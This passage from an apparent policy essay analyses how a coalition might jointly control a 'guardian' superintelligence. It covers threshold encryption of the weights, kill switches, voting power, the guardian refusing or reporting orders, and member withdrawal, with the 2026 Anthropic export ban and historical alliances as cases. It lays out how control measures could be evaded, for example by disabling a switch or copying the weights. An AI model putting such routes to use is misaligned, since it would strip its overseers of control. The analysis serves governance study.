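Allied governments had even less influence. Britain asked for an exemption, and a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. President Macron of France called the American reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist", Dominican Republic Post's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reported. He also said France wouldn't buy models that someone could switch off overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. Bloomberg's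 *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody had done anything wrong, but it would be wrong not to diversify.

The European Union had been offered Mythos only days before. To get it back, the EU had to negotiate with the American government rather than Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

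On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), all of them American (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

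The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a safeguard against the reported bypass and promised the government earlier access to its new models. The EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait longer to test Mythos 5. It began only after months of talks, and by then Anthropic had a newer version that the agency couldn't use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

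### What the two cases show about a guardian

Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the June order was probably not a kill switch aimed at Europeans, as many of them described it. The government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everybody. Export control was the only legal tool the government could use immediately, and export law applies to foreigners. American users also lost the models, which would be unlikely if Europe were the target. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, agrees that the fears were overblown, because the United States has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies.

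This is a good reply to the charge of hostility, at least for the first two weeks. From 26 June the burden was no longer equal, because a hundred American organisations had regained access to Mythos and British and French ones had not. Even so, the United States was restricting a risky product, and there is no sign that it used the order to extract anything from its allies. The case is therefore poor evidence that a leading member would want to redirect a guardian.

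A single minister cut off every ally's access to a commercial model in an afternoon, with a letter that no other department had to approve. This is evidence of how easily one member of a coalition could cut off the others. Coalition members would have a legal right to access under their treaty, which the allies lacked. But Britain lost access to American nuclear information in 1946 despite having a written agreement.

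In both cases, foreigners inside the project were also the first to lose access. The McMahon Act shut out British scientists, and the June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. In a coalition, a similar rule would send home the Dutch and Korean engineers best placed to notice that someone was misusing the guardian. The treaty could guarantee their access, and the US could write that guarantee into its export laws, though Congress could later repeal that provision.

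The trusted-partner list could be as useful to a leading member as a complete shutdown. A government that can restore or withdraw access one recipient at a time gives each ally a reason to stay on good terms with it. When the EU joined Pax Silica in late June, it asked for a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, and Reiners reports that it didn't get even an informal one.

### Nine keys, of which six are enough

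Forethought's plan would protect the guardian's weights from this kind of takeover with threshold control. The project would encrypt the weights and divide the means of decrypting them among the nine founders, so that at least six would have to act together to unlock them.

The mathematics is simple and reliable. The cryptographers Adi Shamir and George Blakley each published a method of secret sharing in 1979. In Shamir's version, suppose that the secret is the number 7 and that any two people should be able to recover it. Choose a straight line that passes through 7 when *x* is 0, such as

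*y* = 7 + 3*x*

and give each person one point on it. The first gets (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 7. One person alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could start anywhere.

To require six people, the project would replace the line with a curve that has powers of *x* up to the fifth. Six points determine the curve, but with only five, it could start at any number. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so that fewer than six points reveal nothing about the secret. The weights are far too large to share conveniently this way, so the project would encrypt them with a short key and divide the key.

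Decrypting the guardian's weights takes six of the nine founders, so the United States would need five partners. The other four Five Eyes members wouldn't be enough, so it would also need at least one of Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Any six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights without the United States, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six exclude it. Any four founders could prevent decryption by refusing, or by losing their parts of the key.

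The keys would therefore distribute power very differently from the votes. Six allies who could never win a vote that the United States opposed could still decrypt the guardian and run it on their half of the chips. The United States would probably not accept that. The project could instead split the key into two halves, both necessary, give one to the United States, and divide the other so that any five of the remaining eight members could recover it. Unlocking the weights would then require the United States and five partners. But if the United States destroyed its half, the allies could never restart the guardian from the encrypted copy.

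In either version, the keys protect the weights only when nobody is using them, because chips need the decrypted weights to run the model. Once six founders have unlocked the weights for the first day's work, the machines in Virginia hold a usable guardian and can keep running it without the keys. Whoever controls the building can also try to copy the weights from the machines. Some chips make copying harder by keeping their memory encrypted and decrypting it only inside the processor. But an owner with physical access and plenty of time is the hardest kind of attacker to stop, and an American company designs most of the chips. It is possible to compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but this requires vastly more computation.

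The coalition could spread the running model across several countries, so that the American sites never held all of it. That would protect joint control much better, but the guardian would be slower and would fail if an attacker cut off one country. The earlier discussion of preventive attack favoured sites that could each carry on alone. The coalition can't combine that independence with the same protection for joint control, because if the American sites could run the guardian after losing all the others, the United States could also run it without its allies.

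### What a kill switch can and can't do

The kill switches in Forethought's plan would still work after decryption, when the keys no longer do. If the United States seized the guardian, another founder could shut down the data centres from abroad. The threat of a shutdown might deter an American president who wanted to use the guardian the same week. It would be less useful against one who had prepared, because American technicians could disconnect the switch or move a copy of the weights to chips that the switch doesn't control.

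A successful shutdown also leaves nobody with a working guardian, while American soldiers still hold the buildings. Under the original key scheme, six of the allies could unlock a stored copy and run it on their own chips. If the United States had also kept a copy, there would be two guardians, each with a mandate to stop the other as a rival superintelligence. This might be worse than letting the United States keep the only one.

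A founder would not shut down the guardian over a small abuse. If Germany learned that the American trade ministry was reading the guardian's files on a foreign negotiation, it would almost certainly complain but leave the guardian running, because a shutdown would leave everyone unprotected from engineered pandemics. The United States would know this, so it could get away with many abuses as long as none was bad enough to justify a shutdown. The members could reduce this problem with smaller penalties, such as suspending the offender's own requests to the guardian for a month, but they would have to be willing to vote for them.

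### Whether votes could stop it

The offender would often have enough votes to protect itself. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could block the two-thirds vote that enforcement requires.

The United States might also be able to pass major decisions alone. Companies that buy any of the 23 per cent of shares for sale get no votes, so if no government has bought any, only 77 percentage points of the shares carry votes, including the 10 reserved for countries in good standing. The United States then has 52 of those 77, or 67.5 per cent, just over two-thirds.

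| Shares that carry votes | American share | Further points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 77: founders and reserved shares | 67.5% | None |
| 78: governments have bought 1 point | 66.7% | None |
| 82: governments have bought 5 points | 63.4% | 2.7 |
| 100: governments have bought all 23 | 52% | 14.7 |

The United States could use its 67.5 per cent of the votes to protect its supermajority, which would end if France bought slightly more than a percentage point. The draft treaty counts excluding a willing applicant as a major decision, so the United States could turn away France and every later government that wanted to buy votes. It could leave the shares to companies, which would bring in money without diluting its control. It could also amend the treaty, or remove the rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single country.

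Forethought surely doesn't intend this. The summary of its plan requires the founders' consent, which would prevent it, but the draft treaty leaves that rule out. Drafters could add it in one sentence, and a smaller founder should refuse to sign until they do.

Founders' consent would stop the United States from changing the rules alone, but it wouldn't help the others enforce the rules against it. For that, the accused member would have to lose its vote in its own case. Under weighted voting, with the American shares set aside and none sold to governments, the eight other founders would hold 15 of the remaining 25 points, or 60 per cent. They would need help from countries outside the coalition to reach two-thirds. A simpler rule would give each of the eight one vote and require six of them to agree.

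Most uses of the guardian would never reach a vote of this kind. The American majority could approve routine administration alone, and the board might well put a search of files the guardian had already collected in that category.

### Should the guardian refuse?

Keys, switches and votes all leave gaps, so the guardian itself could refuse an order from a lone member. In the simplest version, it would act against a foreign state only if the order had valid digital signatures from at least six founders, so it wouldn't have to judge anyone's motives.

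The members could also train the guardian to stop working unless six governments renewed their consent every week. Unlike the keys, this requirement would still constrain the United States once it had the decrypted weights on its own machines. If it cut off its allies, it would soon lose the guardian too, unless it retrained the guardian to remove the requirement, which would take time and might fail. The drawback is that any four governments could stop the guardian by withholding consent, and an enemy might be able to coerce or disable four small ones.

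Signatures don't help when an order is formally correct but has an improper purpose. Suppose the board's American majority votes to have the guardian investigate a Korean company's AI project as a possible danger. The project is harmless, but it competes with an American firm. If the guardian obeys, one member has legally redirected it, but if it refuses, a machine has overruled the board about what the board really wants.

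Someone then has to decide whether the refusal was right. If the guardian decides, it governs its owners, and a mistake in its training could make it refuse to stop a real threat. If the board decides by its usual majority, the United States judges its own request. A panel with one member from each founder would be fairer, if the state that gave the order didn't vote. The refusal could stand until six of the other eight voted to overturn it. In an emergency, the guardian would act only on standing orders that the members had already approved, and the panel would review the action afterwards.

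Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026 and began to seek other suppliers, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Anthropic went to court. On 5 June a national security directive ordered agencies to drop any AI supplier that restricts what officials may do with its products, Chatham House reports. A government with this policy would be reluctant to pay for half of a guardian that could refuse its requests. It might accept the limit if the guardian also refused to serve any group of allies against the United States.

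The members could more easily agree to require the guardian to report orders than to let it refuse them. The guardian would carry out a lone member's formally valid order, but it would immediately send a copy to all nine governments. This would deter most small abuses, since few trade ministries would ask for a foreign negotiator's files if the German and Japanese governments could read the request. American intelligence agencies would object that such reports could expose their sources, and they would sometimes be right. The founders could let a few cleared officials from each country read the sensitive reports, as the Five Eyes countries already do with much of their intelligence. But if the United States could mark any order as too secret even for those officials, it would presumably do so with the orders that the other members most needed to see.

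## When a member leaves the coalition

A member that believed the others were hiding orders from it might decide to leave. It could withdraw lawfully by giving notice and waiting for the notice to take effect, or it could send police into the data centres on its soil and keep whatever they found there. The other members could also expel it. A treaty can offer terms for withdrawal and expulsion good enough that few governments would want to take the machines, but it can do little about a government that has already decided to take them.

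Forethought's draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal or expulsion. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. In either case, the state must give a year's notice. If a Dutch government wanted to leave and an American government wanted to stop it, both would have a legal argument.

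### Exit terms in existing treaties

Under Article 13 of the North Atlantic Treaty, a member can leave one year after notifying the US government. Members gained this right in 1969, after the treaty had been in force for 20 years. They don't have to give a reason for leaving, and the treaty has no procedure for expelling a member.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires less notice, but a departing state must give reasons. Article X lets a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council three months ahead (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Text of the Treaty*). After North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, the Security Council did little until the country tested a bomb in October 2006.

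Iran may be the next state to leave the NPT. In September 2026, Iranian lawmakers were trying to speed up a bill to withdraw, and many argued that staying would bring "nothing but losses" (John, 2026, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*). In October, Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described the country as undecided while the United States continued to wage war on it. A state that gives up a weapon partly for safety has less reason to stay in a treaty once someone attacks it anyway, and a guardian's coalition would ask its members for the same kind of sacrifice.

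Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought took as its model, had the most detailed withdrawal terms, set out in *Article XVI*, which the Japanese space agency JAXA reproduces. A government could leave on three months' notice. It lost its votes as soon as the notice arrived, but its telecommunications operator normally still had to pay its share of earlier commitments. United Nations treaty records show that Taiwan's government gave notice on 10 September 1976 and left on 10 December. According to *Article V*, also reproduced by JAXA, Intelsat owned the satellites and each operator had only a financial interest in them, so a departing member could claim money but not a satellite.

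Intelsat's members could also expel a government that breached its obligations, by deciding that it should "be deemed to have withdrawn". If a guardian's coalition expelled a member for secretly training a superintelligence, the coalition's inspectors would have to leave and the member would keep the project. Suspending the member's votes while the inspectors stayed would be much safer. Expulsion would also be easy to abuse, because the United States might be able to amend the draft treaty alone. A founder should insist that nobody can expel it without the consent of at least six of the other eight members.

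Taking away a member's votes once it gives notice would also matter more here than it did at Intelsat. The departing member could not obstruct the others, but they could then spend three months deciding how the guardian should treat it without giving it a say.

### When states leave

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, summarise the largest study of such departures. They found 488 exits since 1914, of which about four-fifths were withdrawals and the rest forced suspensions. That makes only three or four withdrawals a year across more than 500 organisations, and the rate hasn't risen recently. By some calculations, governments don't carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to leave.

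Researchers have concluded that leaving an international organization is usually a last attempt to bargain. States are more likely to leave when their preferences have moved away from those of the other members, or when their power is declining and they expect to bargain from a weaker position later. Populism and nationalism do not consistently cause states to leave. President Trump threatened in 2018 to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for the country, and withdrew the threat before the waiting period ended.

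The eight smaller founders' leverage over chips would fade, so the most serious threats to leave would probably come early. One advantage is that an early leaver would know less about the finished guardian.

About half of the states that leave international organisations later return, and one departure doesn't usually cause others. But other states are more likely to follow when a powerful state leaves. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left within five years, though they may simply have shared its complaints. An organisation is also more likely to cease to exist when founding members leave. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) argues that leaving damages a state's reputation for keeping commitments, because membership makes its promises more credible.

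These averages cover bodies that deal with timber, tourism and whaling, which a state can usually leave with little disruption. No organisation in the study could disable a former member's computers. The low departure rate may therefore predict fairly well how often members would leave a guardian's coalition, but it is a poor guide to how much harm one departure could do.

### What a departure would have to settle

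| Matter | Danger to the remaining members | Danger to the leaver |
|---|---|---|
| Computers on its soil | It runs its own AI on them | The others switch them off and pay nothing |
| Its part of the key | It helps other leavers to unlock an old copy | It can no longer block anything |
| Its experts' knowledge | They build a rival or reveal the guardian's weaknesses | The others demand control over where they work |
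| Any copy of the weights | It has a guardian of its own | The others suspect a hidden copy and never stop searching |
| The ban on training runs | It starts one as soon as it leaves | The ban still binds it, but it has no vote |
| The guardian's protection | They risk retaliation for a state that no longer contributes | It has to face its old enemies alone, and perhaps the guardian as well |

Money can settle the first of these, but the others are harder. Nobody can make an engineer forget how the guardian works, and a government can't prove that it has no hidden copy of a file. The last two matter most to the departing member, because together they determine whether it becomes a protected neutral or another state the guardian watches. A departing member that expected the worst would have the same motive to attack first as an excluded state, and it would also know where the guardian is vulnerable.

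A departure can also make the encrypted weights harder to unlock. In Forethought's plan, any six of the nine founders can unlock them, and six are still needed after a founder leaves. The table assumes that founders who leave refuse to help.

| Founders remaining | Refusals that block unlocking, old keys | New keys under a two-thirds rule | Refusals that block unlocking, new keys |
|---|---|---|---|
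| 9 | 4 | 6 of 9 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 of 8 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 of 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 of 6 | 3 |
| 5 | None needed; nobody can unlock them | 4 of 5 | 2 |

If Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea left together, the five English-speaking founders would be one short of the six key parts needed to decrypt the guardian's weights. Issuing new keys would solve this, but that also takes six of the old parts, so the members would have to do it before the fourth founder left. If the guardian was still running after that, its machines would hold the decrypted weights, and the five could encrypt those again under a new key. But if the departing members had used their kill switches as they left, the five would have only an encrypted file they couldn't open.

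Issuing new keys also doesn't cancel the old ones. Any six of the original holders, whether or not they were still members, could open a copy of the weights encrypted under the old key. The coalition would have to destroy all such copies each time it changed the keys.

### France in 1966 and Britain after Brexit

In 1966 France left NATO's integrated commands but stayed in the North Atlantic Treaty. In *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Johnson*, dated 7 March, de Gaulle promised that France would still fight beside any ally that suffered unprovoked aggression, but said it would stop placing forces at NATO's disposal and recover full control of its territory. According to Prospect, he had earlier asked where the American nuclear weapons in France were and what they were aimed at, and got no answer. A government that hosted the guardian's data centres without knowing what they were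 doing might come to want the same control over its territory.

France wanted the allied headquarters and the nearly 30,000 allied soldiers stationed in the country out by 1 April 1967, according to CVCE's *Political consultations on defence matters after France's withdrawal*. The U.S. Government (1966) replied that its base agreements were to last as long as the treaty unless both sides agreed to end them sooner. It asked for up to a year of consultation followed by a year's notice. It added that an agreement on nuclear weapons in Germany for French forces to use would lapse, and that France would have financial responsibilities. France kept to its deadline anyway, and the allies left. The headquarters moved to Belgium, and France stayed out of the allied commands for 43 years, according to Blakemore (2018).

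So a host can push out a much stronger ally despite a written agreement, if the ally isn't prepared to fight to stay. But France was unusually well placed because it had tested its own atomic bomb in 1960 and West Germany lay between it and the Soviet army, so the allies could hardly defend Germany without shielding France too. A member leaving the guardian's coalition would have no superintelligence of its own. The allies could also take their weapons with them when they left France, but a coalition could never be sure it had removed every copy of the guardian's weights.

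Britain's loss of access to Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, more closely matches the technical side of leaving. Besides its open signals, Galileo has an encrypted service for authorised government users that is hard to jam or fake, according to EU Space's *Galileo Public Regulated Service*. British companies had helped build the satellites' payloads and the software for this service, and Britain hosted monitoring stations in the Falklands and on Ascension Island.

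Before Britain left the EU, the European Commission shut it out of security discussions about Galileo's future. The Commission suggested that sharing the information with Britain "could irretrievably compromise the integrity" of the system. The UK Government's *Technical Note* of May 2018 objected that excluding British companies could delay the programme by up to three years and add up to €1 billion to its cost. It also raised the question of the money Britain had already paid in. The EU did not give way. Its rules barred outsiders from making the most sensitive parts, because the EU would then depend on a foreign country for them (Centre for European Reform, 2018). Norway had also contributed to Galileo, and it still had no agreement on using the encrypted service.

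Britain could have applied for ordinary user access, but the government thought this wouldn't be enough. Its security advisers concluded that the armed forces should not rely on a signal Britain had not been fully involved in developing, according to the Royal Institute of Navigation's *UK to abandon secure Galileo* (2018). Agence Europe reported that Britain was left with only the open signals and that its companies lost their place in the programme. Britain explored building its own system but dropped the plan in 2020.

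Britain and the EU both acted reasonably in their dispute over the Galileo satellite navigation system after Brexit. Britain couldn't trust a system it couldn't inspect, and the EU couldn't let a non-member see inside. A former member of the coalition would have the same trouble trusting a promise that the guardian would keep defending it. Britain could use the American military GPS signal instead, but a former member would have no second guardian to turn to.

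### Departures by New Zealand, the Netherlands and the United States

New Zealand would be the easiest founder to lose. If the smaller founders' shares matched the size of their economies, its stake in a trillion-dollar project would be about $2 billion, which the others could refund. They would issue new keys, ask its few engineers to keep what they knew secret, and probably go on protecting it, since hardly anyone threatens it. In a similar case in 1985, New Zealand refused a visit from an American destroyer that might have carried nuclear weapons. The next year the United States suspended its promise to defend the country, but New Zealand remained in the Five Eyes.

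The Netherlands would have far more bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands left, it could have ASML stop selling and servicing the machines, or let it sell them to China. But the machines also need German mirrors and lasers and American light sources, so the Dutch couldn't make them for long without help from two remaining members. Each side could badly hurt the other, and threats like that usually end in a bargain.

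If the Netherlands left and sold machines to China, the ban might not cover the sales, because selling a machine isn't training a superintelligence. The remaining members could then vote to widen the mandate without the Dutch. Members could also try to prevent the problem by signing supply contracts in advance that outlast membership, but France expelled American forces despite base agreements that were meant to survive a change of mind. Offering the Netherlands a price it would accept as an outsider would probably work better.

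The United States would have the least reason to leave, because its votes would get it most of what it wanted. In January 2026 it announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, but not the UN, where it has a veto, or the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas consider this pattern typical. The United States would be more likely to ignore its partners than to leave the coalition.

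If the United States did leave, no exit clause could settle the matter. It would already have a working guardian on its soil, so lawful withdrawal would look almost the same as leaving with assets. The other eight members could run a second guardian from their own copy, but they would hardly dare use it to police the United States. Some of them would probably leave too and ask for protection on worse terms.

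### Athens and its allies

In 478 BC, after the Greeks drove back a Persian invasion, Athens and many cities around the Aegean Sea formed an alliance to continue the war. Historians call it the Delian League because it kept its treasury on the island of Delos. When the members swore their oath, they sank lumps of iron in the sea, apparently to show that the oath would last until the iron floated. A few members supplied ships, but most came to pay money instead, and Athens used it to build up its own fleet.

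Naxos tried to leave the Delian League, the alliance led by Athens, in about 470 BC, and Athens besieged it and forced it back in. Thasos revolted in 465 BC after a quarrel with Athens over markets and a mine. It held out for more than two years, then had to pull down its walls, surrender its ships and pay Athens. Thucydides, a historian and Athenian general, partly blamed the allies, because by paying to avoid military service they had financed the navy that defeated them and left themselves untrained for war. The league's treasury moved to Athens in about 454 BC. Thucydides reports a speech in which the Athenian leader Pericles told the citizens that their empire was like a tyranny, and that taking it may have been wrong but letting it go was dangerous.

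Like Athens's allies, the members of a guardian's coalition would pay for a common weapon and give up the means to resist it. A leading member might also share Pericles's fear, keeping its allies in mainly because it was afraid of what they would do once they were free. But Athenian rule also protected the allies by keeping Persia out of the Aegean, and historians still disagree about how much ordinary people in the allied cities resented it.

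Dominant states sometimes let allies leave and sometimes use force to stop them. The United States let France withdraw from NATO's military command in 1966, but the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, days after the Hungarian government announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact. The response depends largely on what the dominant state expects to lose. NATO could defend Western Europe without bases in France, while Soviet leaders feared that the rest of Eastern Europe would follow Hungary. A coalition that thought a departing member might build a superintelligence would be closer to the Soviet position.

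A guardian would also make it much easier to suppress a revolt. Athens needed a long siege to subdue Thasos, and the Thasians could hope for help from Sparta, which eventually defeated Athens. A guardian might disable a member's computers and weapons in a day, and its mandate would forbid any state from becoming a rival power that could help the rebels or defeat the coalition.

### The exit dilemma

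If members could leave freely, keep their chips and ignore the ban, a government could join, learn how the project worked and then build its own superintelligence. If each of the eight smaller founders had a 1 per cent chance per year of doing this, the chance that at least one would do so within ten years would be about 55 per cent. But if nobody could leave, later governments would be bound by their predecessors' choice. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining can leave. The leading member could more safely ignore members that couldn't leave, even if they had votes.

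One compromise is to let a member leave the coalition but keep it bound by the ban. That would stop the technology from spreading, but the departing state would lose its votes and keep its main obligation, making it an excluded state. Few governments would use such a right, so threatening to leave would gain them little.

Much therefore depends on whether members would want to stay. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. Racing improves a state's chance of getting there first, but if the racer wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. Winning safely is worth 1, and coming second is worth 1 − *W*, so *W* measures how much the loser misses. *C* is the cost of a catastrophe on the same scale, and *q* is the rival's chance of winning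 if both pause. With their figure for low technological uncertainty, a state does better to pause alongside its rival when

*C* ≥ 5.18 × *W* × *q* − 1

Treating racing as leaving the coalition and pausing as staying, a member stays if it thinks a catastrophe would cost at least this much:

| How much the loser misses (*W*) | Equal rivals (*q* = 0.5) | Member far behind (*q* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
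| 1 (the winner takes everything) | 1.59 | 3.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 2.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.86 |

Sharing the benefits can therefore keep a member in the coalition when fear of a catastrophe would not. When the loser misses only 0.4, an equal rival stays even if it thinks a catastrophe would be only slightly worse than getting nothing. A member that is far behind needs better terms than an equal rival, although Forethought's plan gives the smallest members the least. Trust matters even more. If an equal rival is racing anyway and *W* is 1, the threshold for pausing rises to 8.86. A member that suspected the United States of using the joint project as cover for one of its own would be in nearly that position.

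The model has only two players, who each choose once, and neither can stop the other from racing. It therefore applies to the years before the guardian works. After that, a state that left the coalition couldn't race, and members would benefit from staying whenever they lived better than outsiders. The coalition could widen that gap by treating members better or outsiders worse.

An exit clause could help counteract the second method. If every member that left automatically got the same guarantees as an outsider in good standing, small members would have a selfish reason to make those guarantees generous. The coalition could also offer a departing member a refund for its computers, a standing order to defend it for ten years, and a seat on any panel that reviewed the guardian's actions on its territory. New Zealand could accept terms like these, and the Netherlands might if it were paid enough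 for its machines, but they would do nothing to restrain the United States.

Under renewable consent, the safeguard against redirection, the guardian stops unless six founders keep renewing their consent. This would restrain every member. It would also let any four leave together without becoming subjects, but only because the guardian would stop, leaving the world unguarded.

The coalition could instead allow free exit until the guardian started work and restrict it afterwards. Members who left would have less dangerous knowledge to take with them, and members could still credibly threaten to leave while negotiating the mandate. But governments would have to commit themselves before seeing the guardian do anything.
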